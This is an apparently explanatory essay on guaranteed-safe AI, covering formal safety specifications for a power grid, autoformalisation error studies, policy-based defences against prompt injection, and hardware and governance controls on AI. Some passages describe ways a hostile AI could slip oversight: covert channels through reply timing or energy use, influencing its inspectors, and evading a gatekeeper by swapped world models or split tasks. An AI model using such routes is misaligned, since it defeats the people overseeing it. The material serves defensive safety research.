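Nobody knows a good value for *N*. Dalrymple once suggested that 2 bits a day might be acceptable, but gave no derivation. At that rate, an AI would need almost 14 years to send 10,000 bits. The grid would exceed the limit even with unique plans, because a new plan every five minutes gives the AI 288 chances a day to answer or decline. The operator could stay within the limit by having the AI submit one controller a day, if the controller is provably unique and turns measurements into dispatch plans by fixed rules.

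A safe total number of bits is hard to find because bits measure how many different messages the AI could send, which is a poor guide to how a message affects its recipient. A wrong one-bit answer to "Should we evacuate the city?" could kill thousands of people, while a thousand bits of random noise would do nothing. The effect also depends on what the recipient already believes and whether they act alone.

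Experiments would not establish the safe number of bits either. To test whether 1,000 bits are safe, researchers would have to expose volunteers to the most harmful 1,000 bits that a very capable AI could devise. If they used a weaker AI, the result might not hold for a stronger one. The reader who proposed the limit suggested using the first few bits to find out how many more would be safe, but then the first estimate of the safe limit would depend on the AI's own answers.

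The same reader listed further complications. A thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year, so different periods should have different limits. The AI could also send information through the time it takes to reply or the energy it uses. An operator can prevent it from using reply time by releasing every answer at a fixed time, even if the AI finishes early. Researchers who inspect the AI's internal workings also receive information, so the AI could influence people this way unless the limit covers what the researchers see.

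Finally, an AI can change people's minds without telling them anything, for example through a drug or an infection that alters their judgment. A safety specification would therefore need separate rules about the physical environment even if it limited information perfectly.

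## Specifications written for one deployment

Most of the universal rules would let the grid's AI cut off the dialysis patient, and the others depend on a definition of harm or divergence that nobody has settled. Engineers who write rules for one grid can do without such a definition. They can find out which homes have medical equipment and limit how long those homes go without power:

for every registered home and every period of 24 hours, minutes without power ≤ 30

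A task-specific specification covers hazards that are too local for any universal rule, using quantities that people in the field already measure. For example, a smart meter can record whether a home has power, so the verifier can check a plan without anyone first deciding what "harm" means. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification for a medical research AI could limit how dangerous the molecules it finds may be.

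### From translating code to diagnosing disease

Some tasks are much easier to specify than others, as two examples in the same paper show. In one, an AI translates a program from the language C into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. The main requirement is that the two programs behave identically:

for every permitted input *x*, new program(*x*) = old program(*x*)

The new program must also be free of the listed kinds of security vulnerability. The world model only has to describe which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do. Nobody has to write out what the new program should do, because the old program already defines it. The specification still has gaps, because the new program must reproduce the old one's mistakes, such as a wrong tax calculation, and the list includes only the kinds of vulnerability that somebody thought of.

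In the other example, an AI diagnoses diseases. Its specification asks for precise diagnoses based on the patient's symptoms, insights into the causes, and effective treatment recommendations. The world model has to describe the human body and anything in the environment that contributes to disease. A verifier cannot check any of the specification's requirements as written, because doctors often disagree about a diagnosis and a treatment that works for most patients may harm a particular patient.

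A hospital could make the specification easier to write by narrowing the task. For example, it could require the AI to flag at least 99% of scans that show a tumour wider than 5 millimetres. It would also need to limit false alarms, because an AI that flags every scan would meet that requirement. Each such change makes the specification clearer but the task smaller, and the final specification would cover reading one kind of scan, which is only a small part of diagnosing disease.

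Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a difficult concept by specifying the behavior of the whole system. Nobody can formally state which pixel patterns show a pedestrian, but engineers can state that a car must not hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for systems with parts that resist formal description. The verifier then has to allow for the mistakes the car's image recognition will make.

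### Writing the dialysis rule

Ammann describes most of the steps of writing a specification in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and in the 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI*. For the dialysis rule, they might go like this:

1. *Elicit the requirements.* The engineers ask control-room staff, hospitals and customers what could go wrong. Ammann notes that this knowledge may be tacit, incomplete or spread across several groups. A nurse may know that some patients use dialysis machines at home overnight, but has no reason to tell the grid operator until somebody asks.
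2. *Formalise them.* The engineers turn each answer into a formula. Their first draft says that no registered home may lose power for more than 30 minutes at a time.
3. *Search for counterexamples.* A narrow AI looks for plans that satisfy the draft but would surprise the people who wrote it. It finds one that cuts off a home for 29 minutes, restores the power for one minute and then repeats this all night, so the home has no power for 58 minutes of every hour.
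4. *Revise.* The engineers limit the total time without power over 24 hours instead. Then they search again, because the new rule may have its own gaps, or may be so strict that no plan passes after a storm.
5. *Record the versions.* The engineers note who changed each rule and why. If somebody later wants to delete a rule that seems pointless, they can see whom it protects. Ammann also wants software that stores rules as structured objects and not as plain text, so that when two teams make incompatible changes, it can show which constraint they violate.

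Ammann would not let AI do all of this alone, because the specification would then inherit the AI's mistakes, or its hidden aims if it had any. Human experts would stay in charge, with AI assisting them. This works only if people can check formal specifications, which is a separate problem.

Experts have limited time, so it helps to ask them only about cases that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a system called TiCoder that does something similar for computer programs. If a user asks for a program to "find the shared elements from two lists", the AI writes several candidate programs, finds an input on which they give different answers, and asks the user which answer is right. It might ask whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2]. If the user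 says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep duplicates.

In a small study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. But the method reveals an ambiguity only when the candidates differ, so if every candidate specification for the grid leaves out home dialysis, nobody will get a question about it.

### Forbidden regions and Goodhart's law

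The dialysis rule follows Ammann's approach of forbidding certain regions of the *state space*, the set of all conditions the system could be in, without trying to describe everything people want. A forbidden region can be larger than necessary, so engineers who aren't sure whether a line fails at 500 or 520 megawatts can forbid anything above 480. This costs some money, but it is much easier than describing a good life for everyone who uses electricity.

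The main objection to this comes from *Goodhart's law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a plan could satisfy a limit on hospital admissions by blocking the road to the hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for a powerful planner may have to be very accurate.

Forbidden regions are less vulnerable to this than a score the AI tries to maximise, because the AI gains nothing by moving further from a region it already avoids. However, the AI is usually still optimising something else, such as cost. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans that satisfy every rule causes a harm the rules don't cover. An operator who chose one of these plans at random would face a 0.01% risk. An AI that searches a million of them for the cheapest will encounter about 100 harmful ones. If plans that neglect somebody's needs tend to be cheaper,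 the cheapest plan may well be harmful, and the risk could be close to 100% under the same rules.

Wider safety margins don't solve this, because engineers can only widen the regions they have thought of. Replacing the instruction to minimise cost with a fixed budget would help, though not against a hostile AI. Ammann's approach therefore seems right for hazards that somebody can name, but hazards that nobody has named remain the main danger.

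### How often AI misses the intent

AI will probably have to write much of any large specification. Translating requirements from ordinary language into formal language is called *autoformalisation*. Let *I* be the set of behaviours that the user intends to allow, and *S* the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is faithful when *S* = *I*. It is too weak if *S* contains something outside *I*, and too strict if *S* leaves out part of *I*. (Researchers call the absence of these faults "soundness" and "completeness", but they disagree about which is which.) No program can directly test whether *S* = *I*, because only the user knows what *I* is. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) builds this problem into its definitions.

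Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. To measure how often AI-written specifications fail to capture what the user means, researchers need problems where the intent is already precisely defined. Programming contests are useful for this because their organisers have many test cases that separate right answers from wrong ones.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 581 programming contest problems and asked them to specify the valid inputs and the correct outputs. It then tested each specification on official test cases and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. A specification counted as faithful only if it gave the right verdict on every test. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote faithful specifications for 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models did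 so for 57.8% and 51.1%, and three open-source models for between 21.5% and 25.5%.

Many of the failures were specifications that were too weak. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 76.6% when the researchers checked only that a specification accepted what it should, but 57.8% when they also checked that it rejected what it should. A safety specification that is too weak is worse than one that is too strict, because harmful plans can then pass with a valid proof.

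The models could often solve the problems they failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues found that Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. It also mislabeled 49 of its wrong specifications as correct when it reviewed 191 of them.

Human experts make such mistakes too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems with specifications written by people. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Many of the human specifications were too weak. The agents' own specifications were valid for up to 98.8% of the problems, but this figure relies mostly on the agents' judgment, and Codex's record as a judge is a reason to be careful with it.

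Lahiri describes a case in which expert reviewers mistakenly rated an AI-written specification as "strong". The specification, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. A program that always returned an empty list would have passed. An automated method found the mistake by changing correct outputs into wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them. Grid engineers could similarly alter a safe plan so that it cuts off a hospital, then check whether their specification rejects it. How well the method works depends on the alterations that people or their tools generate.

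What the AI sees while writing a specification can also affect its accuracy. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement together with a program that might or might not meet it. Of the 1,403 C programs, 903 contained errors. A faithful specification should have made these 903 fail verification, but some passed, either because the specification was too weak to expose the error or because the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into it. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve this. For GS AI, the lesson is to finish the specification before the AI proposes a plan, so that the plan cannot influence the rules it has to meet.

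These studies don't measure the error rate in real deployments. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested and may do better. But a contest problem is short and states everything that matters, while nobody has a complete written statement of what a power grid should avoid. Small error rates also add up. If a specification has 100 rules and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

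### What better proofs change

By late 2026, AI systems had found machine-checked proofs of major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. For many purposes, finding a proof is no longer the main obstacle. In the CLEVER audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed on its first attempt to prove 102 of its 161 specifications equivalent to the human ones. Only four of these failures happened because it ran out of time. According to its own explanations, most happened because the human specification was wrong or the problem had two reasonable interpretations.

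This progress makes stricter specifications more practical. Engineers can include rules and details they would once have left out because the proofs were too difficult, and the gatekeeper should block fewer safe plans for lack of a proof. A good prover can also help engineers test a draft specification. For example, they could use it to try to prove that no permitted plan leaves a registered home without power for 31 minutes in a day. If it finds a counterexample instead, the draft has a mistake.

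However, mathematicians agree on the statement of a theorem long before anyone proves it. There is no such agreement about what a grid specification should say, and a prover cannot detect that the engineers forgot a patient whose machine isn't on the register. A stronger prover could make such gaps more dangerous, because it would certify some strange plans that exploit them and that a weaker prover would fail to certify. The gatekeeper would then let those plans through.

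### Rules that an AI writes for each task

Several working systems write new rules for each task, and some combine them with standing rules. These systems protect AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or banking software. The main threat is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. To prevent this, a program checks every tool call against a policy before the call takes effect. The program is like a gatekeeper, but it usually has no world model, so it checks the call itself and not its consequences.

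*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for every request. If a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might forbid deleting anything and let the agent send messages only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The model that writes the policy receives only information that the developer trusts, such as the request and a list of email addresses, so an attacker's email cannot influence the policy.

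Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks and compared it with fixed policies. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a loose fixed policy that banned only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a strict fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. The loose fixed policy did not block it. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and used a single attack. The protection also depends on how well the policy-writing model infers what the user wants.

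Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to combining universal and task-specific rules. It applies standing rules first, and the task rules cannot permit anything that the standing rules forbid. It differs from G ∧ T in that it allows any call the standing rules explicitly permit, even if the task rules would have blocked it, so standing permissions have to be very narrow.

An agent may turn out to need another tool halfway through a task, so Progent lets a language model propose changes to the task rules. An automatic solver compares the old rules with the new ones. A change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, but somebody has to approve a change that adds any. In one set of tests, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

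On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful as before. On the Agent Security Bench, another standard test, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every change. When a person reviewed the changes on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. But these results mostly concern the task rules. The standing rules on AgentDojo permitted some harmless tools and forbade nothing, and the Agent Security Bench tests had none. *Bounded Agents* (2026) includes a later test of Progent with policies written by people. No attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack.

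VeriGuard (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds formal proofs. A language model turns a security request into a small program that will approve or reject the agent's actions, along with formal constraints on that program. VeriGuard prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous and tests the program, and then a verifier proves that the program meets the constraints. This happens once for each agent, before it starts work.

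Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of the attacks on the Agent Security Bench succeeded, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, none did. None succeeded either when a second language model simply judged whether each action broke the rules, but this simpler guard usually left the agent less useful:

| Model | Tasks completed with no attack | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, simple AI guard | Under attack, VeriGuard |
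|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Both security and usefulness depend heavily on how the system responds to a violation. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed nothing. Telling the agent what it had done wrong and asking for a new plan kept it useful, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Doing this and also blocking the forbidden tool call gave the results in the table.

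When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification, so the proof could not reduce them further. A proof could still matter against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. But it shows only that the program meets constraints that a language model wrote, and Miculicich and colleagues say that a user has to check that those constraints are the right ones.

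*ActGov* (2026) describes a system that separates the two kinds of rule more clearly. Its "hard invariants" apply whatever the task, while other rules set conditions that particular actions must meet. A language model revises the rules, using records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict and records of successful attacks to find missing ones. A new set of rules takes effect only after a solver proves that it preserves the invariants. This process closely resembles the one for the dialysis rule, except that missing rules are found from attacks that have already succeeded.

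All of this is good evidence that software can enforce rules written for a single task without making an agent useless. It is much weaker evidence that the rules cover every harm, because the benchmarks mostly measure whether an outsider can make an agent do something unrelated to its task. The dialysis patient faces a different danger, because an agent that runs the grid must have permission to send plans to power stations, and a harmful plan uses the same tool as a safe one. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents another system for enforcing task policies and lists the same limitation, that the system may allow actions it should block if the policy is incomplete.

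An agent that an attacker has taken over could deliberately look for such actions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Conseca and adds that the design assumes the model writing the policies is safe.

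## Malicious or careless task specifications

The *principal*, the person or organisation that sets the AI's task, can be the source of harm, because a verifier only checks a plan against the specifications it is given. The tests of prompt injection don't cover this case, since they assume that the user wants something legitimate and that the attacker is an outsider. If a principal specifies that a certain district must stay without power for a week, the AI can look for a plan that achieves this, and the verifier can certify the plan unless a universal rule forbids the blackout. The proof makes the plan more dangerous because it shows that the plan will work.

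Some principals forget a hazard, and others want to do harm. A saboteur with more access could change the universal rules or the world model instead of the task specification.

### A forgotten hazard

The engineers who left home dialysis out of the grid's specification would fix the omission if someone told them about it. If no universal rule covers the harm, a person has to notice it, and to do that they need to see what a plan would do, not only that it met the specification. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple suggests showing people the simulated consequences of plans, but only so that they can spot safety rules they forgot to write. The AI gets no reward for pleasing them, so it lacks the usual incentive to fool them.

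The simulation has to include the harm, though. A nurse looking at a map of homes without power at 3 a.m. might think of dialysis patients, but the map won't show which homes have a dialysis machine. Publishing the specification would let more people look for gaps. For example, a kidney charity might point out that the register of medical equipment omits patients who rent their machines.

### A principal who wants to do harm

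Reminders don't help when the principal left a rule out on purpose. The universal rules and reviewers from outside the principal's organisation then have to stop the plan. What they need to detect depends on where the harm happens. A harmful dispatch plan cuts off power directly, so a universal rule against long blackouts can block it whatever the principal's motive.

Malicious specifications are much harder to catch when the AI produces information that the principal takes away and uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of searching a computer system for vulnerabilities. The system's owner and a criminal could submit the same specification and get the same proof, because they differ only in whether they later use the results to repair the system or to break into it.

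A universal rule could ban such searches for everyone, but this would hurt defenders too. It could instead require evidence that the principal owns the system. Someone trusted would have to check that evidence, which would give them the power to decide who may use the AI. Where the harm requires a physical step, controlling that step may be easier. For example, a whitelist can restrict a DNA synthesiser regardless of what its user intends.

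Dalrymple thinks that people have to solve misuse before accidents, because catastrophic misuse becomes possible at a lower level of technology.

### Replacing the model of human behaviour

In Dalrymple's example of misuse, someone changes the world model by replacing the Open Agency Architecture's agnostic model of human behaviour with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The AI's arguments would still be purely descriptive, but the controller it submitted would probably try to persuade people once in use.

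Suppose the grid operator wants to reduce evening demand by 50 megawatts (MW) with a probability of at least 98%, and the AI may send text messages. Under the agnostic model, people might ignore every message, so the AI cannot get a plan approved by relying on messages. Under the detailed model, a false warning that the street is about to lose power might reduce demand by 50 MW with a probability of 99%. Under the same specification, the plan to send that warning would now be approved unless another rule forbids it.

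If *H* is the set of behaviours that the model allows, the verifier requires:

minimum over *h* in *H* of P(goal met | π, *h*) ≥ 0.98

Removing behaviours from *H* can only raise this minimum, so the gatekeeper still approves every plan it approved under the wider model, and may approve more. Removing a safety rule has a similar effect. Adding behaviours or rules can only make the gatekeeper stricter. A program could therefore accept stricter changes automatically and send the others for approval, as Progent does with an agent's permissions. This approach suits a DNA laboratory better than a power grid, where a saboteur could make the rules so strict that the gatekeeper blocks every plan during a storm.

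If someone replaces the model, checking individual plans will not reveal it, because every proof is valid relative to the new model. The gatekeeper has to check the model and the rules themselves. For example, each proof certificate could contain a digital fingerprint of both, and the gatekeeper could compare these with a list of approved versions. Whoever approves the versions must understand what a change allows. This may be difficult, since a detailed model of human behaviour would look like an improvement and might produce better demand forecasts.

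Staff at the organisation that builds the AI are best placed to make such a change. In 2024, Dalrymple's research programme asked for proposals on how to govern these organisations, including decision procedures they could adopt in their bylaws. An insider or a thief might also run the AI without the gatekeeper. To prevent deliberate misuse, Dalrymple relies on almost worldwide limits on computing power, with monitoring to enforce them.

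### Harm spread over several tasks

Suppose two power lines supply a city, and either can carry the whole load. One department asks for a plan to close the coastal line for repairs, and the verifier proves the plan safe because the northern line can carry the load. Another department asks for a plan to close the northern line on the same day, and the verifier proves that plan safe because the coastal line can carry the load. Carrying out both plans would black out the city. In general, proving that two plans are each safe does not prove that they are safe together.

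A malicious principal can exploit this by dividing a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless, perhaps ordering them through different companies. For the power lines, the operator can prevent this by adding every approved plan to the world model before checking the next. Prevention is harder when the AI supplies information, because the principal can combine the answers in a place the world model doesn't cover.

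Dalrymple would apply safety rules to whole trajectories, partly so that a good outcome cannot justify harmful steps. But if each trajectory covers one task, these rules miss harm spread over many tasks. To catch it, a rule would have to cover the whole history of outputs, including those given to different people who might be working together.

Work on limiting computing power offers a partial model for such a rule. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting a *guarantee processor* between each AI chip and the rest of the world. The processor attaches a signed receipt to each result, stating how much computation went into it, and later processors add their own contributions. If three chips contribute 40, 35 and 45 units to one AI model, each is below a limit of 100, but the receipts show a total of 120. Receipts can also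 prove that a data centre ran no secret jobs, if the reported jobs account for its entire capacity.

A rule that covers the history of tasks would likewise need a record that stays with each output. Otherwise, a principal could present the AI's earlier work as their own. Petrie and colleagues face a similar problem when someone passes off computation as training data, though they expect to be able to solve it.

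The record must also cover every supplier. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can split the work between several others, or between countries. Ansari reviews a proposal for each provider to track a customer's total computing time and set warnings for when it approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers would have to share these totals to detect work split between them.

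The comparison fails because danger doesn't add up the way computation does. Two harmless answers can be dangerous together, while a thousand harmless answers can stay harmless. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 tasks contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The verifier could instead check each new task against a model in which the principal makes the worst possible use of everything received so far. This takes only one check per task, but the model must include what people can do with information and what else they can find out. If it makes cautious assumptions about both, the gatekeeper may soon refuse nearly everything that regular customers request.

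A record that can reveal dangerous combinations of tasks would also reduce privacy, because it would have to contain much more about what each person asked for than a receipt for computation does. Such a receipt can hide the details and show only that the total is below the limit.

### Who has to approve a change

No single person should be able to replace the model of human behaviour. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a procedure for changing the rules in AI chips that would also suit a gatekeeper's rules and world model. The chips accept a new set of rules only if every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, has signed it. Each set expires after a fixed period, such as three months, so nobody can keep using an old version with a known flaw. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a majority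 can extend the current rules.

Requiring every signature makes the rules hard to abuse. For example, a group of countries could not slow down a rival's chips without the rival's signature. But every approver can also block a new restriction, so the rules are only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver wants. The alternative is a vote. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state with four votes can block it alone, and the major states would probably insist on having that many.

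Extending old rules also creates problems. If one approver could do it alone, it could publicly sign stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needs a majority of three approvers, any two can threaten to let every chip lock up unless the third gives them what they want. An approver that found a way around the rules on its own chips could also veto the repair and remain the only one able to evade the rules.

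Some of the rules could restrict future rules, for example by allowing only changes that make the rules more permissive, which protects chip owners from abusive restrictions. It seems better, though, to make a universal safety rule easy to tighten and hard to loosen. That would also make it easier for a government to impose restrictions for political reasons, so the choice depends on whether people fear dangerous AI more than abusive governments.

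Secrecy would probably add little protection. The most capable attackers on an international system are the participating states, which would know how it works anyway, so publishing it mainly helps independent experts find mistakes. This argument applies better to universal rules than to task-specific ones, which may contain private information. A grid operator, for example, could publish the rule about registered homes without publishing the addresses. Ammann's 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI* calls for proof certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive data.

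### Rules enforced by the chip

Approval procedures work only if people cannot ignore them. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would place a guarantee processor and the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could block any computation that breaks the approved rules. It could also encrypt a powerful AI model so that the model runs only on approved chips with certain safeguards switched on. If those safeguards included the gatekeeper, someone who wanted to change the world model would need the approvers' signatures or a way to defeat the hardware.

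Dalrymple devised the original concept, in which each chip would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself. The software would have no bugs, nobody would be able to tamper with the chip, and no authority would need to know who owned it. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider key parts of this infeasible for early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and many safety properties still lack definitions precise enough for it to check. Nobody should fully trust new tamper protection until it has been widely used. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the chips, which requires a register of their locations and owners.

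Governments could instead use the chips only to prove what computations the chips had run, and punish anyone who broke the rules or refused to provide proof. Such an agreement would probably be more stable between states, because if one side cheated, the other could abandon the limits at once. It would be less effective against terrorists, who may not care about punishment.

None of this is available yet. Ansari classes FlexHEG among the mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take four more years. If the work began at the end of 2026, deployment would be wide enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Hardware rules are easiest to introduce while only a few companies can make advanced chips, and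 Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the development would take. The guarantee processor would also be a single point of failure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

Even perfect hardware would not help a principal who forgot a hazard. The chip would faithfully enforce the incomplete rules.

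Political agreement may take longer to reach than the engineering takes to complete. Ammann's revision describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than it seemed in 2024, and the programme has shifted its focus to making society more resilient. In the meantime, a grid operator could start with local approvers, for example by requiring signatures from its regulator and an independent laboratory before anyone loosens the rules.

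### Bargaining over the specification

Approvers who can veto each other's proposals need some way to agree. Dalrymple suggests letting everyone with a stake submit their own world models and specifications, then looking for a *Nash bargaining solution*. This is the option with the largest product of gains, where each party's gain is how much better the option is for them than a baseline. For two parties with utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ and baselines *d*₁ and *d*₂, it maximises:

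(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

An option that gives either party less than their baseline is not allowed. Suppose households and factories are bargaining over three specifications for the grid:

| Specification | Value to households | Value to factories | Product if both baselines are 0 | Product if the households' baseline is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
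| C | 1 | 9 | 9 | Not allowed |

The compromise, B, wins when both baselines are zero. If households would get 3 without a deal, A wins instead, so the choice of baseline can decide the result.

Dalrymple proposed a *random dictator* baseline for bargaining among all of humanity. One commenter took this to mean the outcome each person could expect if someone chosen at random decided what a superintelligence does. The commenter objected that a few fanatics could then dominate the bargaining, because some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture and a superintelligence would be very effective at torturing them. If the chance of choosing such a person is one in a billion, but the result would be a trillion times worse than an ordinary bad day, everyone's baseline includes an expected loss equal to 1,000 bad days, and people might accept terrible terms to avoid it.

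Dalrymple replied that the dictator would choose only among *Pareto improvements*, which make nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence. An outcome *x* is allowed only if:

for every person *i*, *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(no superintelligence)

Torture makes its victims worse off, so no dictator could choose it. The commenter agreed that this was an important difference, but argued that ruling out everything that makes someone worse off leaves nothing to choose from. Suppose Gregg and Jeff both want heretics punished but disagree about who the heretics are, so that everybody is a heretic to at least one of them. Improving anyone's life then makes the world worse to Gregg or Jeff. Both would also reject any AI that lets heretics go unpunished, whatever they were offered in return. Two such people among billions could rule out every improvement, so the superintelligence would do nothing.

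Leaving some people out of the bargaining may not solve this. If the only parties are Bob, who considers half of humanity heretics, and Dave, who wants everyone to have as good a life as possible, they could still agree to make the heretics' lives much worse and everyone else's much better. Bob would accept because the deal punishes the heretics, and Dave would accept because it raises the average quality of life.

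The disagreement is about what "worse off" means. If it means only that a person's own life goes worse, Gregg loses nothing when someone else's pain ends, and supplying clean water to everyone could count as an improvement. But Dalrymple asked for improvements "both by their own lights and from a depersonalized well-being perspective", and by Gregg's own lights the world has got worse. Ignoring Gregg's wishes about other people seems right, but someone has to make that moral judgment before the bargaining starts, and a rule that ignored all such wishes would also ignore Dave's kindness. The commenter would instead give each person influence over the preferences the AI adopts about that person, but accepts that this idea is still vague and would not be enough for safety by itself.

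Bargaining looks more promising for a single power grid. The baseline can be today's electricity supply, and many plans could probably improve on it without making any customer's supply less reliable. Dalrymple's programme funds six teams to study how specifications and verification can reflect society's values. The teams will still have to decide who gets a veto, since each additional veto can only reduce the number of specifications everyone accepts.

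## Human approval of verified plans

After everyone with a veto has accepted a specification, someone must still decide whether to let the AI act on it. In the 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple proposes that groups of stakeholders make a go/no-go decision on every new deployment. A stricter rule would require a person to approve each verified plan. Under either rule, which harms people can catch depends on what they review.

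### What the person looks at

On the power grid, a person could approve several different things:

| What the person approves | When | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | When a rule changes | Whether the rules leave out a harm |
| The assumptions in the world model | When the model changes | Whether, for example, the coastal wind farms could produce more than 320 megawatts |
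| The risk bound | Before each deployment | Whether the risk is low enough |
| Sample trajectories | Before each deployment | Whether anything in the simulated runs looks wrong |
| The plan itself | Every five minutes | Whether to send these numbers to the power stations |

A person can add least to the last of these decisions, because the verifier has already calculated the most that each line could carry and nobody could recheck the figures for 200 power stations in five minutes. People are more useful for finding missing rules and bad assumptions, so Ammann's 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI* would have them concentrate on those. They would approve fewer things but examine each one more carefully. If the programme succeeds, a small team could supervise many more AI agents, including in domains that today need human oversight at every step.

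The assumptions can be very hard to check. Under the Open Agency Architecture, people would check a model of much of the world line by line. The model would use infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning when some probabilities are unknown. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, has claimed that only three people in the world fully understand the main series of articles on it, according to Kolly and Segerie. A model of a power grid could use more familiar mathematics, but its reviewers would still need to know both power engineering and the modelling language.

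Sample trajectories are easier to follow because a nurse can watch a simulated evening without reading a formula. ARIA, the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI, suggests that AI assistants could help people review them. But a few examples usually miss a rare harm. If a plan causes harm in one out of 1,000 simulated runs, a reviewer who watches 20 random runs has only about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999^20) of seeing it.

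Time limits turn approval into a recurring task. In Kolly and Segerie's account, the AI that makes high-level plans might run for a week, and the narrow systems it directs for about a minute each. When the week ends, people can start again if they don't like the result. By then they have a week of records to review, and perhaps a family's complaint about a power cut. But a week without problems is weak evidence about a harm that happens once in several years, and it may make reviewers too willing to renew approval. Shorter periods limit the damage from a missed flaw but require more decisions. A weekly limit requires 52 approvals a year, and an hourly limit requires 8,760.

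### Misreading a rule

Many formal specifications use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, G means "always", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". Suppose engineers want a rule that a home without power must have power again three steps later, and they write:

off → X X X on

This formula applies only to the first moment. If the home has power at the start, the formula allows any number of blackouts afterwards. A rule for every moment needs a G at the front:

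G(off → X X X on)

A reviewer who knows what the rule is for may add the missing "always" in their head without noticing. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, found this mistake even among researchers who already knew some LTL. The team began the project after a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly in a research talk and the rest of the audience didn't notice.

Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later put similar questions to people they reached through a symposium of leading researchers. That survey also covered a less familiar version of the logic, for sequences that end. The table shows how many of the answers were wrong:

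| Group | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 24 people reached through the symposium | 20% | 34% |

A reviewer mostly describes formulas, which is the easier task. Even so, the researchers misdescribed about one in six, and the formulas were short and about simple things such as three coloured lights.

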